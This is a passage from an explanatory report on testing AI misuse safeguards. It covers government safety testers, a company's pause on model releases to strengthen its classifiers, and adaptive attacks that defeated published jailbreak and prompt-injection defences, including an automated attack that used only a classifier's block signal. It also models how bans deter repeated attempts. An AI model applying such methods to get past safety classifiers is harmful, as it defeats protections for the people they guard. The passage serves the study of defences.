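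Government testers can provide a more independent check, though much of what they find reaches the public through the companies. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but it gives no success rate. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, but that the time experts needed to find one for biological misuse had risen from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

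Access to unreleased models isn't guaranteed. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1 (Kelly 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The system card for version 5.2 again has a section on the institute's tests (Mowshowitz).

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). That report combines the pause with a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, but Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals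 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) treats the two separately.

The pause doesn't imply that the classifiers had become worse, because a jailbreak that works once in 100,000 attempts does more damage when the model is more capable. A classifier that is good enough for one model can therefore be inadequate for a more capable one.

### Known prompts and adaptive attackers

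The main objection to most of these results is that researchers tested the defences on prompts written before the defences existed. A real attacker can study a defence and change tactics. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, for example, it inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests, using a method adapted from StrongREJECT. It had to drop many of the examples because even older models handled them all safely. A high score on the remaining examples is still weak evidence of how well a model would resist a new jailbreak.

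*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, strongly supports the objection. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks raised the rates above 90% for most of the 12. By this standard, the self-play results for role-play are provisional, because the test characters came from a search against a different model. A fairer test would restart the search against the finished defender and report how many attempts it needed.

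Stronger commercial defences can fail in the same way. In February 2026 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which describes an automated attack that relies only on whether a classifier blocked each attempt. The attack found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which had withstood thousands of hours of attempts by people, and it also got past GPT-5's input classifier.

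But the attack set off the classifiers many times while it was learning. The researchers concluded that companies should look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as checking each one. The usual reply to the objection is that a defence that an attacker can eventually beat may still slow them down and reveal them before they succeed.

A simple model shows how much detection can add. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt gets the attacker banned with probability $b$. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

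$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,b}.$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and nobody is ever banned, an attacker who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually. If one failure in ten leads to a ban, the chance falls to about 17%. But an attacker who can open ten accounts has about an 84% chance, so bans work much better when the company can link accounts to a person or detect the same method elsewhere. The adaptive tests in *The Attacker Moves Second* had no bans, so their success rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of how often real attacks would succeed.

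The reply is convincing for complicated crimes committed through a company's own service. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 needed thousands of requests, and that activity exposed them. Making an attack take seven hours instead of ten minutes also puts off casual users, although one skilled person can find a jailbreak and sell it to many others. The reply is much weaker for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can monitor or ban someone who runs a model on their own computer.

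Detecting attacks and then responding to them is a weaker defence for personal data than for anything else. A stalker may need only one correct address, and a company can't take it back afterwards. There also isn't always an attack to detect. Novak, for example, got his own number by asking an ordinary question. A defence for this kind of information has to work the first time, which favours keeping the information out of the training text and restricting what the assistant can look up.
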